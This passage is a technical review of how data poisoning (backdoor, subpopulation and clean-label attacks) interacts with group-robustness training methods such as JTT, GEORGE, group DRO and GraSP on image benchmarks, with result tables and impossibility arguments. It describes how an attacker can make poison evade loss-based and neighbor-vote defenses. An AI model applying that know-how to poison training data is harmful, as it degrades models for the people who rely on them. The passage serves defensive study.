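Random errors fall mostly on common groups because those have more members, but an attacker can choose where the errors go. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues attacked two methods that look for rare groups without group labels: JTT, which repeats misclassified examples, and GEORGE, which runs group DRO on clusters. Poison made up 1% of the training data in the backdoor and clean-label attacks and 2% in the subpopulation attack. The backdoor and subpopulation attacks gave images from a common group the label of the rarest group's class. The clean-label attack slightly altered images from the rarest group and kept their labels.

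They first measured how much of each group the two methods picked out for extra weight:

| Method, data and attack | Poison | Rarest group | Landbirds on water | Common groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 94.6% | 36.9% | 5.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 98.2% | 94.6% | 38.7% | 4.8% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, clean-label | 100% | 96.2% | 35.3% | 5.4% |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 99.9% | 96.7% | n/a | 9.8% |
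| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 98.5% | 93.4% | n/a | 12.5% |

JTT finds the rarest group very well and the poison slightly better. The explanation is different for the clean-label row, where the poison consists of correctly labeled waterbirds on land, and JTT selects them for the same reason it selects the untouched ones. On three datasets from Spawrious, another image benchmark, JTT picked out between 97.4% and 100% of the poison but at most 10% of any genuine group.

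Picking out poison matters only if the extra weight helps the attacker. To isolate that effect, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues ran each method in three versions:

1. In the ideal case, they removed all poison by hand from the set that the method was about to amplify. The poison stayed in the training data with its ordinary weight.
2. In the standard case, they ran the method as designed.
3. In the worst case, they put all the poison into the amplified set.

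| Method, data and attack | Attack success, ideal | Attack success, standard | Attack success, worst | Worst group, ideal | Worst group, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.5% | 20.4% | 20.9% | 81.4% | 78.0% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, subpopulation | 0.8% | 31.4% | 24.0% | 82.3% | 61.6% |
| JTT, Waterbirds, clean-label | 13.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 75.9% | 76.1% |
| JTT, CelebA, backdoor | 0.3% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 79.2% | 79.3% |
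| GEORGE, Waterbirds, backdoor | 0.4% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 79.3% | 77.3% |

The standard and worst cases are close because the methods already select nearly all the poison in the standard case. On CelebA, the amplified poison takes the backdoor from useless to almost always effective. The usual checks don't reveal this, since worst-group accuracy is the same with and without the amplified poison and average accuracy differs by one point (82.6% against 83.6%).

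The clean-label result is weak. The attack had only five target images, so each misclassified target adds 20 percentage points to the success rate, and the ideal case averages 13.3% because the attack missed in one of three runs. With 100 targets, the success rate was 8.6% in the standard case and 5.6% in the ideal case, a real but small difference.

The attacker doesn't need to know the groups. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues chose images to poison from a CelebA class without regard to group, the backdoor still succeeded 90.7% of the time for one class and 97.3% for the other.

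They also compared JTT with ERM under the subpopulation attack on CelebA, where success means a relative loss of accuracy on the attacked group:

| Poison share | JTT, attack success | ERM, attack success | JTT, worst group | ERM, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 82.2% | 43.3% |
| 0.5% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 83.3% | 41.1% |
| 1% | 14.1% | 0.1% | 77.9% | 45.0% |
| 2% | 46.8% | 0.3% | 48.2% | 45.6% |

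This attack barely affects ERM. But ERM misclassifies more than half of the worst group even without poison, so a developer who expects at most 1% poison of this kind would still serve that group far better with JTT. At 2%, JTT's advantage for the worst group has almost disappeared, and the attacked group has lost nearly half its accuracy.

Other methods find hard examples differently, for instance by looking for disagreement among several models or between early and late versions of one model. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these methods to amplify poison as well, because different measures of difficulty tend to give similar results. They also tested AFR, which retrains a network's last layer with more weight on badly fitted examples. On MultiNLI, the success of a subpopulation attack with 1% poison was 14.4% with AFR and 5.3% with ERM.

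### From 1% of the data to 11% of training

A little poison can matter so much in the Waterbirds data because it falls in a small group. The backdoor images (1.0% of the data) are recorded in the same group as the genuine waterbirds on land (1.2%), so they make up $1.0/2.2$, or 45%, of that group.

A method that gives equal weight to each of the four groups gives this group 25% of the total. The poisoned examples then get $0.45\times25\%$, or about 11%, and the genuine waterbirds on land get about 14%. Under group DRO, the poisoned examples' share can rise further if the group's loss stays high.

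JTT arrives at almost the same figure without any group labels. With upsampling factors of 20 and 100 (the Waterbirds experiments above used 100), the selection rates for the backdoor give these shares of training:

| Group | Share of the data | Selected by JTT | Share at factor 20 | Share at factor 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison | 1.0% | 98.5% | 7.7% | 10.8% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 94.6% | 8.9% | 12.4% |
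| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 36.9% | 11.9% | 15.6% |
| Two common groups | 94.0% | 5.0% | 71.5% | 61.2% |

The common groups keep most of the weight even though JTT selects only 5% of them, because 5% of a large group is still many images. For the same reason, the poison's share stays below about 12% however large the upweighting factor is.

### Results that the shares do not explain

If the share of training decided the outcome, milder upsampling would weaken the backdoor. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues found the reverse on Waterbirds:

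| Upsampling factor | Poison's share of training | Attack success | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7.7% | 66.6% | 72.3% |
| 50 | 9.8% | 28.8% | 79.6% |
| 100 | 10.8% | 20.4% | 78.0% |
| 150 | 11.2% | 29.4% | 64.6% |

They call this surprising and offer no explanation. The figure for 150 is unreliable because its standard deviation over three runs is 34 points, but the gap between 20 and 100 is much larger than the variation between runs. A developer can't assume that lowering the factor is a safe compromise.

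The poison's share of training doesn't predict the backdoor's success across the two datasets either. On CelebA, with a factor of 50, the same arithmetic gives the poison about 7.5% of training, less than on Waterbirds, yet the backdoor worked 97.7% of the time, compared with 20.4% on Waterbirds. One difference is the number of poisoned images, about 1,640 on CelebA and 48 on Waterbirds. That would agree with the language model experiments of Souly and colleagues, in which the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their percentage. The network also matters, since replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 on Waterbirds raised the success rate from 20.4% to 70.6%.

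An attacker can also pick the wrong images to poison. On CelebA, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues made backdoor poison from each of the four groups in turn:

| Group that the poison came from | Average loss without poison | Attack success with JTT |
|---|---|---|
| Men, not blond | 0.07 | 97.7% |
| Women, not blond | 0.16 | 97.4% |
| Blond women | 0.79 | 91.2% |
| Blond men | 1.90 | 0.1% |

Poison made from blond men failed completely, apparently because the wrong label matched the model's usual mistake. Their average loss of 1.90 means that the model typically gives a blond man's true label a probability of about 15%, and "not blond" about 85%. A blond man relabeled "not blond" therefore has a low loss, so JTT is unlikely to select the image. In an easy group, by contrast, the model is sure of the true label, so a wrong one gives a very high loss.

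Poison can also have a low loss because there is a lot of it. A white square in the corner is a simpler pattern than a bird, and a network that sees the square often enough can learn it early. Some defenses therefore look for examples that are unusually easy to learn. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues argue that these defenses suit strong attackers, and that a realistic attacker can't insert enough poison to make it easy to learn. Their backdoor experiments give this view limited support. At 2% poison on Waterbirds, the attack success rate was 59.8% with JTT as designed and 0.6% without amplification, so the poison still depended on extra weight.

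The comparison between DRO and trimming would change if the poisoned examples had low loss. Suppose the mislabeled example in the ten-loss batch had a loss of 0.05 instead of 4.0. CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ would put all its weight on the two minority examples, as it should. Trimming 10% would remove a minority example and keep the mislabeled one. DRO would do no more harm here than ERM, but it wouldn't help against the attack either, because the model has already learned what the attacker wanted.

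### Group DRO with known groups

JTT and GEORGE have to infer which examples belong to rare groups. Group DRO instead uses group labels on the training data and gives all members of a group the same weight, so it can't upweight a single mislabeled example without upweighting its whole group. How well this protects against wrong labels depends on whether they are spread evenly over the groups.

*Focus on the Common Good* (2021) includes a test with two groups of 450 examples and one of 100, where 20% of the labels in one of the larger groups are flipped. Group DRO trained only on the group with the flipped labels and ignored the clean minority.

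A short calculation shows why it could not get away from that group. If nothing in the inputs reveals which labels are wrong, the best a model can do is to give the recorded label a probability of 80% on average, for an expected loss of

$$-0.8\ln 0.8-0.2\ln 0.2=0.50 .$$

The loss on the clean groups can fall close to zero, so the noisy group remains the worst no matter how long training runs, unless the model is large enough to memorize the flipped labels.

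The same paper proposes an alternative called CGD, which gives more weight to groups whose gradients point in the same direction as the other groups' gradients. Training on such a group also lowers the loss on the other groups, while training on wrong labels mostly doesn't. In this test CGD lowered the worst group's test loss from 0.35 to 0.25. On handwritten digits with a deep network, it raised worst-group accuracy from 85.9% to 88.8%.

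Group DRO did better in *Understanding Domain Generalization* (Qiao and Low, 2024), which tests how methods for shifted data cope with random label noise. In one of its datasets, Colored MNIST, a handwritten digit's color agrees with its label 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but mostly disagrees in testing. Group DRO treats each environment as a group. As label noise increased, ERM's accuracy fell quickly, and group DRO had a clear advantage over it.

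This result is consistent with the failure in *Focus on the Common Good* because Qiao and Low added noise at the same rate in both environments. If 25% of the labels in each environment are wrong, then 25% of the training weight falls on wrong labels no matter how group DRO weights the environments. Reweighting can only shift training toward the environment where color is less useful, which helps. Qiao and Low add that concentrating on the worst group slows memorization of wrong labels, at least for a while. When they trained four times as long with 25% noise, group DRO memorized the wrong labels, as ERM did.

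The advantage also vanished on photographs. Qiao and Low used the four groups of Waterbirds and CelebA as environments, let ERM use the group information too, and flipped 10% of the labels. Worst-group accuracy was as follows:

| Data | ERM, clean | Group DRO, clean | ERM, 10% flipped | Group DRO, 10% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 84.9% | 61.4% | 61.9% |
| CelebA | 88.1% | 87.6% | 63.1% | 63.0% |

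Both methods lost about the same amount, around 25 points. Qiao and Low's group DRO results on clean data are lower than those of Sagawa and colleagues, which Qiao and Low attribute to a limited search over training settings.

They also have an explanation for why ordinary training suffers so much on rare groups when labels are noisy. Take $n$ examples, and let a shortcut such as the background agree with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of them. Then flip a share $\eta$ of the labels. A large network that fits everything must memorize whatever its main rule gets wrong:

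- A model that recognizes the birds gets only the flipped labels wrong, so it memorizes $\eta n$ examples.
- A model that uses the background gets the flipped labels wrong where the shortcut holds, and the correct labels wrong where it doesn't. It memorizes $\gamma\eta n+(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)n$ examples.

A model that relies on the background must memorize $(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)n$ more training examples than one that recognizes the bird, where $1-\gamma$ is the fraction of examples on which the shortcut fails and $\eta$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Waterbirds has 240 images where the shortcut fails, so the difference is 240 examples with clean labels, 192 with 10% noise and 96 with 30%. Memorizing more examples requires larger parameters, and gradient descent tends toward the solution with the smallest ones, so label noise reduces the advantage of learning what a waterbird looks like.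 Qiao and Low prove a version of this for linear classifiers with more parameters than examples.

More recent experiments with known groups go up to 30% noise. In Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*, the worst-group accuracies with randomly flipped labels are:

| Data and method | Clean | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
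|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, group DRO | 90.6% | 72.9% | 54.3% | 52.2% |
| Waterbirds, KNN-RAD | 91.0% | 82.4% | 74.7% | 68.9% |
| Waterbirds, POTER | 90.9% | 89.4% | 87.9% | 85.3% |
| CelebA, group DRO | 89.3% | 66.9% | 59.5% | 54.8% |
| CelebA, KNN-RAD | 83.9% | 80.0% | 78.1% | 70.2% |
| CelebA, POTER | 90.4% | 87.6% | 82.8% | 78.2% |

Group DRO loses more than 34 points on both datasets. The comparison doesn't include an ERM model trained on the same noisy labels, so it doesn't show that worst-case weighting caused the loss. Qiao and Low's results suggest that ERM would also have lost many points.

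Random noise can still be very uneven across groups if a developer builds the groups from the recorded labels, as one normally has to. With 10% of the Waterbirds labels flipped, about 350 landbirds on land are labeled "waterbird", while about 50 waterbirds on land keep their correct label. The recorded group "waterbird on land" is then 87% landbirds. With equal group weights, landbirds on land would get 25% of the training weight with the right label and 22% with the wrong one, so the model could learn almost nothing from them. At 30% noise, 96% of the recorded group is mislabeled.

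*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (Cao, 2026) gives an efficient algorithm, with a theoretical guarantee, for training a single neuron with group DRO when the groups are known and the label noise is arbitrary. The trained neuron's loss under the worst weighting of the groups is within a constant factor of the best that any neuron can reach. However, that best loss is also measured on the noisy labels, so if one group has so many wrong labels that every neuron fits it badly, a neuron that does poorly on a clean group can still satisfy the guarantee.

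### Help from a small clean set

POTER, the method that Jo and colleagues propose, was much more robust than group DRO in their table, and it doesn't use the loss to set weights. It needs a validation set with correct labels and group labels, from which it takes images of the rare groups as a reference. It weights each training image by how well its features from a pretrained network match those of reference images with the same recorded label. A landbird on land mislabeled "waterbird" gets a low weight because it doesn't match the reference images of waterbirds on land.

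KNN-RAD, by Stromberg and colleagues, replaces each label with a majority vote among the most similar images before identifying hard examples. This works when wrong labels are scattered but fails where they are dense. When Jo and colleagues flipped labels only in the two rare groups of Waterbirds, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy was 88.1% with 10% of those groups' labels flipped and 7.5% with 60% flipped. POTER reached 78.3% at 60%.

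*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) also relies on a clean set with group labels. Its method, GSR, trains the network normally on 90% of the training data, then retrains the last layer on the remaining 10%, weighting each example by how much it helps the groups in the clean set. Flipping up to 40% of the labels in that 10% hardly changed worst-group accuracy, and almost all mislabeled minority images got weights near zero. This tested only the retraining step's robustness to label noise, because the labels used to train the rest of the network were left unchanged.

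All these experiments use random label flips. POTER depends on a mismatch between image and label, and an attacker who inserts altered images with correct labels would not create one.

### An attempt to combine both kinds of method

*Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) reports that label noise and genuine differences between groups of data look alike in both their loss values and the similarity of their features. This is a reason to expect problems if a developer without a clean reference set runs a poisoning defense first and a group robustness method afterwards.

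Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested JTT combined with EPIc on Waterbirds with the backdoor attack. EPIc removes rare groups along with the poison. In this experiment it flagged suspicious images, and JTT left them out of its upsampled set. EPIc flags more images the longer it runs, so the researchers stopped it after 3, 5 or 7 passes through the data. For comparison, they also ran JTT alone and JTT with a perfect detector that flags exactly the poison.

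| Defense before JTT | Worst-group accuracy | Attack success | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 20.4% | 86.7% |
| EPIc, 3 passes | 76.5% | 14.8% | 91.9% |
| EPIc, 5 passes | 73.4% | 6.7% | 82.8% |
| EPIc, 7 passes | 42.3% | 0.9% | 93.4% |
| Perfect detector | 81.4% | 0.5% | 91.0% |

Reducing the attack success rate below 1% lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 35 points, because by then EPIc had flagged most of the waterbirds on land. The same run had the highest average accuracy, so a developer who chose by that metric would have picked the worst model for the rare group.

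Stopping after 5 passes looks like a reasonable compromise. It cuts the attack's success by two thirds and lowers worst-group accuracy by 4.6 points, which is less than the variation between runs. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack's success, and so would have to choose the stopping point without that measurement. Two more passes lower worst-group accuracy by another 31 points. The experiment covers one dataset, one attack and one pair of methods, and a different pair might do better. The perfect detector shows that resisting the attack and preserving worst-group accuracy are compatible on these data, and that the difficulty is identifying the poison.

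Checking inputs when the model is in use didn't solve the problem either. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues tested STRIP, which perturbs each input and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become. A backdoored model should stay confident when the trigger is present, because the trigger alone determines the prediction. But on models trained with JTT, no threshold caught the triggered images without also catching clean ones. The researchers think JTT's strong regularization is part of the cause, since it makes the model uncertain about every kind of input.

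## Telling a minority group from poison

With a perfect detector, JTT performed well on waterbirds on land and also defeated the backdoor, but building that detector required knowing which images the attacker had planted. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether an algorithm without that knowledge can be both fair to unlabeled groups and robust to outliers. They expected this to be difficult because an attacker can create a group of high-loss examples that looks just like a minority. The answer depends on whether the training data contain enough information to tell the two apart and whether the loss captures that information.

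### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose 10,000 photographs of skin lesions include 100 of pale pink lesions with the diagnosis "malignant". In one world the pink lesions are a rare cancer that lacks the usual dark color, and the diagnoses are right. In the other they are harmless, and an attacker has changed all 100 diagnoses from "benign" to "malignant". The argument that no method can handle both worlds has four premises:

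1. The developer has only the training data, without biopsy results or a record of who supplied which photograph.
2. The attacker can alter a share $\varepsilon$ of the data that is at least the group's share, here 1%.
3. The developer has no assumption about clean data that would exclude either world.
4. Patients with pink lesions will turn up in use, and their correct diagnosis differs between the two worlds.

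Both worlds then produce the same training distribution, so any algorithm returns the same model in both, or the same distribution over models if it uses randomness. Let $e$ be the probability that this model calls a pink lesion benign. Its error rate on the group is $e$ if the cancer is real and $1-e$ if the diagnoses are false. These rates add up to 1, so the error is at least 50% in one of the worlds, which is no better than random guessing.

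The argument depends mostly on the second premise. If the attacker could change only 40 of the 100 diagnoses, 60 would stay correct in either world, and the majority diagnosis would be right. A developer could use that majority, but only after working out that the pink lesions belong together. An attacker who can only add examples, as in Huber's model, needs almost the same budget. Adding 100 pink lesions with the opposite diagnosis makes the two diagnoses equally common among pink lesions, and requires $\varepsilon = 100/10{,}100$, or 0.99%.

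The fourth premise is easy to overlook. If no patient with a pink lesion came to the clinic, the developer could fit the false diagnoses without harming anyone. Backdoor attacks satisfy this premise because the attacker supplies the inputs that contain the trigger.

Developers can do something about the first and third premises, since a single biopsy could show whether they are dealing with a minority group or poison. The argument also doesn't apply to the Waterbirds experiments, where the poisoned images show landbirds on land and 72% of the training set consists of similar photographs labeled "landbird". The data therefore contain the information needed to find the poison, although it can't be found from a single loss value per image.

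### Fair learning from corrupted data

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved a version of this argument that holds even if the developer has group labels. They measure unfairness between two groups by the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between the groups' rates of positive decisions, and the equal opportunity gap, which is the same difference among people who deserve a positive decision.

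Their adversary knows the algorithm and all the data, but it can replace only randomly selected examples, each selected with probability $\varepsilon$. This makes it weaker than the adversary in the strong contamination model. In the examples it replaces, it can falsify group labels as well as class labels.

The construction has two common inputs, which are the same in both worlds, and two rare ones, which are not:

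| Rare input | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | Group 0, correct label 1 | Group 1, correct label 0 |
| $x_4$ | Group 1, correct label 0 | Group 0, correct label 1 |

The developer must choose between two classifiers, one perfect in world A and the other perfect in world B. In world A, the adversary uses its budget to add the world B versions of $x_3$ and $x_4$, and in world B it adds the world A versions. When the rare inputs have a suitable frequency, the training data contain both versions equally often in either world. Any algorithm therefore picks the wrong classifier at least half the time in one of the two worlds.

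With $\varepsilon=1\%$ and a group 0 that makes up 5% of the population, the wrong classifier errs on about 1% of all examples but on 10% of group 0. The right one makes no errors. More generally, if the two groups have shares $P_0$ and $P_1$, the wrong choice raises the demographic parity gap by at least

$$\min\left\{\frac{\varepsilon}{2P_0P_1(1-\varepsilon)},\ 1\right\}.$$

In a second construction, the unfair classifier has the best possible overall accuracy, so an accuracy check cannot reveal the damage. The gap then grows by at least $\min\{\varepsilon/(2P_0),1\}$. At $\varepsilon=1\%$ the two bounds are:

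| Share of the smaller group | Extra gap, accuracy also falls | Extra gap, accuracy stays optimal |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 points | 2.5 points |
| 5% | 10.6 points | 10 points |
| 1% | 51 points | 50 points |
| 0.5% | 100 points | 100 points |

Collecting more data does not help, because the bounds hold for any sample size. Konstantinov and Lampert show that two natural learning methods come within a constant factor of the bounds when data are unlimited, so a developer can still get a useful guarantee for a group much larger than $\varepsilon$.

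These worst cases depend on restricting the developer to two classifiers. A developer who could also choose a classifier that gives everyone the same answer could eliminate the gap, but the model would be useless. Demographic parity also penalizes accurate classifiers when the groups really differ. In the first construction with a 5% group, even the perfect classifier has a gap of 89 points, so the increase in group 0's error from 0 to 10% describes the harm better than the gap does.

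The kind of corruption matters too. Konstantinov and Lampert cite a 2020 result by Blum and Stangl that fairness constraints can cancel out the effects of corrupted data when the corruption follows a particular kind of bias, but they study an adversary that follows no such pattern.

### Does poison have a higher loss than a minority?

Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues proved a narrower impossibility result for methods that use only the loss. Their setting has two classes and one other attribute with two values, such as the background. The attacker flips the labels of examples from the easiest group.

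Let $p_g$ be the average probability that a first model gives to the correct label in group $g$. The two class probabilities add up to 1, so poison made from this group gets an average of $1-p_g$ for its false label. If the easiest group has $p_g=0.95$, poison made from it gets 0.05. The proof assumes that the attacker plants too little poison for the model to learn, so no poison gets an average of 0.95 or more for its false label. Every genuine group must then have an average above 0.05, because poison made from a group at 0.05 or below would get 0.95 or more. Poison from the easiest group therefore has a lower average probability than every genuine group.

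The theorem extends this from averages to single examples. Take one poisoned example and one minority example, and let $d$ be the gap between their average probabilities. Assume that the two probabilities are independent and have the same standard deviation $\sigma$. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity falls far to one side of its average, and it gives

$$\Pr(\text{minority loss}<\text{poison loss})\ >\ \left(\frac{(d/2)^2}{\sigma^2+(d/2)^2}\right)^{2}.$$

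For this probability to reach 90% with a gap of 0.6, $\sigma$ must be below about 0.07.

A hard minority rarely meets these conditions. A gap of 0.6 means that the model gives the minority's correct labels an average probability of at least 0.6. With so small a spread, it would already classify nearly all of them correctly, so JTT would select almost none of them. On CelebA, the average losses correspond to probabilities of roughly 15% for blond men and 7% for poison made from non-blond men. With a gap of 0.08, $\sigma$ would have to be below 0.01, so the model would have to give all blond men almost the same probability. Cantelli's inequality is conservative, and poison may well have the higher loss under looser conditions, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

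More basically, the theorem proves that poison and minority examples have different losses, yet Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues conclude that a loss threshold will fail to separate them. With a gap of 0.6 and $\sigma$ of 0.07, a cutoff halfway between the two average losses puts at least 95% of the poison on one side and at least 95% of the minority on the other. Their conclusion does hold for methods that amplify everything above a single threshold, because the poison lies above it too. A method with two thresholds could amplify the examples between them and discard those above the upper one, as DORO, the subject of the next section, does.

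An informed attacker can get below the upper threshold by starting from different images. Going by average losses on CelebA, a non-blond man whom the attacker labels "blond" has a loss of about 2.7, while a non-blond woman given the same label has a loss of about 1.9. Genuine blond men average 1.90. These estimates are rough, since they treat every member of a group alike and ignore the trigger. But they suggest that poison made from non-blond women would have about the same loss as blond men in the same recorded class, so no pair of thresholds would separate them. The backdoor worked about equally well with poison made from either group, so the attacker loses almost nothing by using images of non-blond women.

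### Group labels and their errors

With group labels, a developer can identify which examples to protect without using the loss. The labels' usefulness depends on how many are correct, which Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) examined in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*. They kept the class part of each group label correct and flipped the domain part, such as the background in Waterbirds or the sex in CelebA, for a share of the examples.

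Even a few errors do a lot of damage, because the common groups are so much larger than the rare ones. Suppose each of two rare groups makes up 2% of the data and each of two common groups 48%. If 10% of the background labels are wrong, a recorded rare group contains 1.8% genuine members and 4.8% strays from a common group. Equal weights for the four recorded groups should give each rare group 25% of the training weight. Their formula for the weight that its genuine members actually receive gives:

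| Wrong background labels | Recorded size of a rare group | Weight on its genuine members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 25% |
| 5% | 4.3% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 25% | 2.0% |

When 50% of the labels are wrong, they are pure noise, and the weights are the same as in ERM. Stromberg and colleagues prove, for a simplified model in which all groups have the same spread, that worst-group accuracy declines steadily to the ERM level as the errors increase. This happens whether the developer gives rare groups more weight or discards examples from common ones.

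They propose a method called Regularized Annotation of Domains (RAD), which ignores the group labels. RAD trains a linear classifier on a network's features with a penalty strong enough that it learns little beyond the shortcut, such as the background. It then marks the examples that this classifier gets wrong as the minority and retrains the network's last layer with extra weight on them. The worst-group accuracies were:

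| Data | Group weights, correct labels | 5% wrong | 20% wrong | RAD | No reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1% | 82.6% | 78.7% | 83.5% | 44.3% |
| MultiNLI | 74.3% | 69.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% | 65.4% |
| CivilComments | 81.1% | 81.0% | 80.7% | 81.6% | 58.6% |

On CelebA, RAD is the better choice once 5% of group labels are wrong. On MultiNLI, 20% wrong labels remove nearly all the benefit of having them. Wrong labels have little effect on CivilComments because its comments split fairly evenly between those that mention an identity and those that do not, so mislabeled comments do not overwhelm any group. The settings for all the methods were chosen using a separate set with correct group labels.

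Group labels do little against poison. If contributors write the labels, an attacker can write whatever suits the attack, as Konstantinov and Lampert's adversary does. Careful annotation by the developer's own staff doesn't solve the problem either, because a landbird mislabeled as a waterbird is still grouped with the waterbirds on land when its background is recorded correctly. RAD identifies the minority by classification errors, so it has the same weakness as JTT. In a later paper, Stromberg and colleagues flipped 20% of the class labels, and RAD's worst-group accuracy fell from 91.2% to 50.7% on Waterbirds and from 83.9% to zero on CelebA.

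### Neighbors in feature space

The later paper's remedy is KNN-RAD, which corrects each image's label by a majority vote among its nearest neighbors before RAD identifies hard examples. The neighbors are the images with the most similar features in an already trained network. The same vote can be used before SELF.

The vote is effective because random errors rarely form a local majority. If 20% of labels are wrong and an image has 15 neighbors of its own class, the chance that at least eight of them have wrong labels is 0.4%. At 40% it is 21%, which is why noisier data need more neighbors. Stromberg and colleagues found that a single round of voting corrected most of the errors. The worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds were:

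| Method | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
| RAD after the vote (KNN-RAD) | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |
| SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| SELF after the vote | 92.7% | 89.6% | 88.2% | 82.4% |

Voting could in principle erase a minority group, since the neighbors of a rare image may mostly belong to the other class, but that did not happen here. Without wrong labels, the vote lowered KNN-RAD's score by 0.3 points on Waterbirds and did not lower it on CelebA.

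It helped that the network had learned its features from clean labels and that the retraining images came from the validation set, where about 11% of images are waterbirds on land, compared with 1.2% in the training set. Jo and colleagues measured only 74.7% for KNN-RAD at 20% noise, so the result depends a good deal on the setup.

The same vote would be less effective at repairing group labels. Training a network to separate classes packs each class tightly together in feature space, but it does not similarly reward keeping the groups within a class apart.

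To survive the vote, an attacker's planted images need to be one another's neighbors. With 15 neighbors voting, nine nearly identical images would be enough, because the other eight would form a majority for each one. The Waterbirds backdoor used 48 images. Stromberg and colleagues acknowledge that errors persist where a small cluster is especially noisy.

Whether a backdoor produces such a cluster probably depends on the network that computes the features. A network trained on clean data has not learned to respond to a white square, so a poisoned landbird would sit among ordinary landbirds and the vote would correct its label. If the network was trained on the poisoned data, the square may place the images close together. The experiments cover only random flips, so this is a guess. Clean-label poison already has the right label, so a vote that confirms the label has no effect.

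### Clusters of gradients

Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering*, address Hashimoto's question directly, with a method called GraSP (Gradient Space Partitioning). It uses the same kind of signal as EPIc but keeps more of it. EPIc's simplified gradient reduces to the loss when there are only two classes. GraSP takes the gradient with respect to the classifier's own weights, which for logistic regression on features $x$ is

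$$(\hat p-y)\begin{bmatrix}x\\1\end{bmatrix},$$

where $\hat p$ is the predicted probability of class 1. This is the feature vector multiplied by the model's error. Well-fitted examples shrink toward zero and merge into one cluster, whatever their features. Badly fitted examples keep their features nearly unchanged. A genuine waterbird on land and a mislabeled landbird may both have an error near 1, but their gradients point in different directions because the birds differ.

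GraSP works as follows:

1. Train a classifier with ERM and compute the gradient for each example.
2. Within each class, measure the angles between the gradients after subtracting their average.
3. Run DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that forms clusters where points are dense and leaves points in sparse regions unassigned.
4. Discard the unassigned points as outliers and run group DRO with the clusters as groups.

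Zeng and colleagues contaminated Waterbirds by flipping 2% of the labels and blurring or otherwise degrading another 3% of the images. They scored the recovered groups with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random grouping. GraSP scored 0.75 with and without the contamination. GEORGE scored 0.28 on the clean data and 0.26 on the contaminated data. GraSP's clustering method scored 0.04 when applied to features instead of gradients.

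Better groups did not always produce better models. The worst-group accuracies without added contamination were:

| Method | Waterbirds | CivilComments | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 60.8% | 46.6% | 47.1% |
| GEORGE | 75.2% | 59.0% | 44.2% |
| GraSP | 68.5% | 68.0% | 47.4% |
| Group DRO, true groups | 86.7% | 69.4% | 46.3% |

GraSP nearly matches group DRO on CivilComments without using any group labels, even to choose its settings. On COMPAS it beats ERM by less than half a point, and on Waterbirds it trails GEORGE, although GraSP's groups are far more accurate.

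The accuracies Zeng and colleagues report on contaminated Waterbirds are hard to interpret because they probably include a copying error. GraSP's 67.98% worst-group and 90.04% average accuracy are identical to its figures for CivilComments, and GEORGE's figures for the two datasets also match. A small synthetic dataset with 5% flipped labels gives cleaner evidence of robustness, with worst-group accuracy of 80.0% for GraSP and 53.3% for ERM. But all the worst-group figures on that dataset are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had only 15 test points.

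GraSP assumes that outliers are isolated from one another as well as from the genuine groups. Random flips and blurred images fit this assumption, but a set of planted images with the same trigger and the same false label probably does not. Their gradients would be similar, so DBSCAN could accept them as a group, and group DRO would then train the model to lower that group's loss.

Nobody has reported this test for GraSP, but experiments with GEORGE suggest a similar result. When Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues let GEORGE choose the number of clusters automatically, it still produced a small cluster that consisted mostly of poison and waterbirds on land. DBSCAN may also make the opposite error and discard a genuine group whose members are too few or too varied to form a dense region.

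### Small trusted sets

Verified examples remove the first premise of the argument from two worlds, because they come from the clean distribution. Some recent poisoning defenses use a set of 10 to 1,000 verified examples and remove the training examples that differ most from it. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect these defenses to remove minority examples too, because a trusted set with the same mix as the training data contains few of them. A random sample of 100 Waterbirds images has about a 30% chance of including no waterbird on land, and a sample of 1,000 includes about 12.

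They suggest a set with equal numbers from each group but did not test one. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the images, so a developer assembling such a set has to look through about 2,100 images to find 25 of them. Searching only among images with the label "waterbird" and a land background is faster, but poison makes up 45% of those images in the backdoor experiments, so about 11 of the first 25 would be poisoned. Someone therefore has to check each label against the bird in the image, and the equivalent check for a skin lesion is a biopsy.

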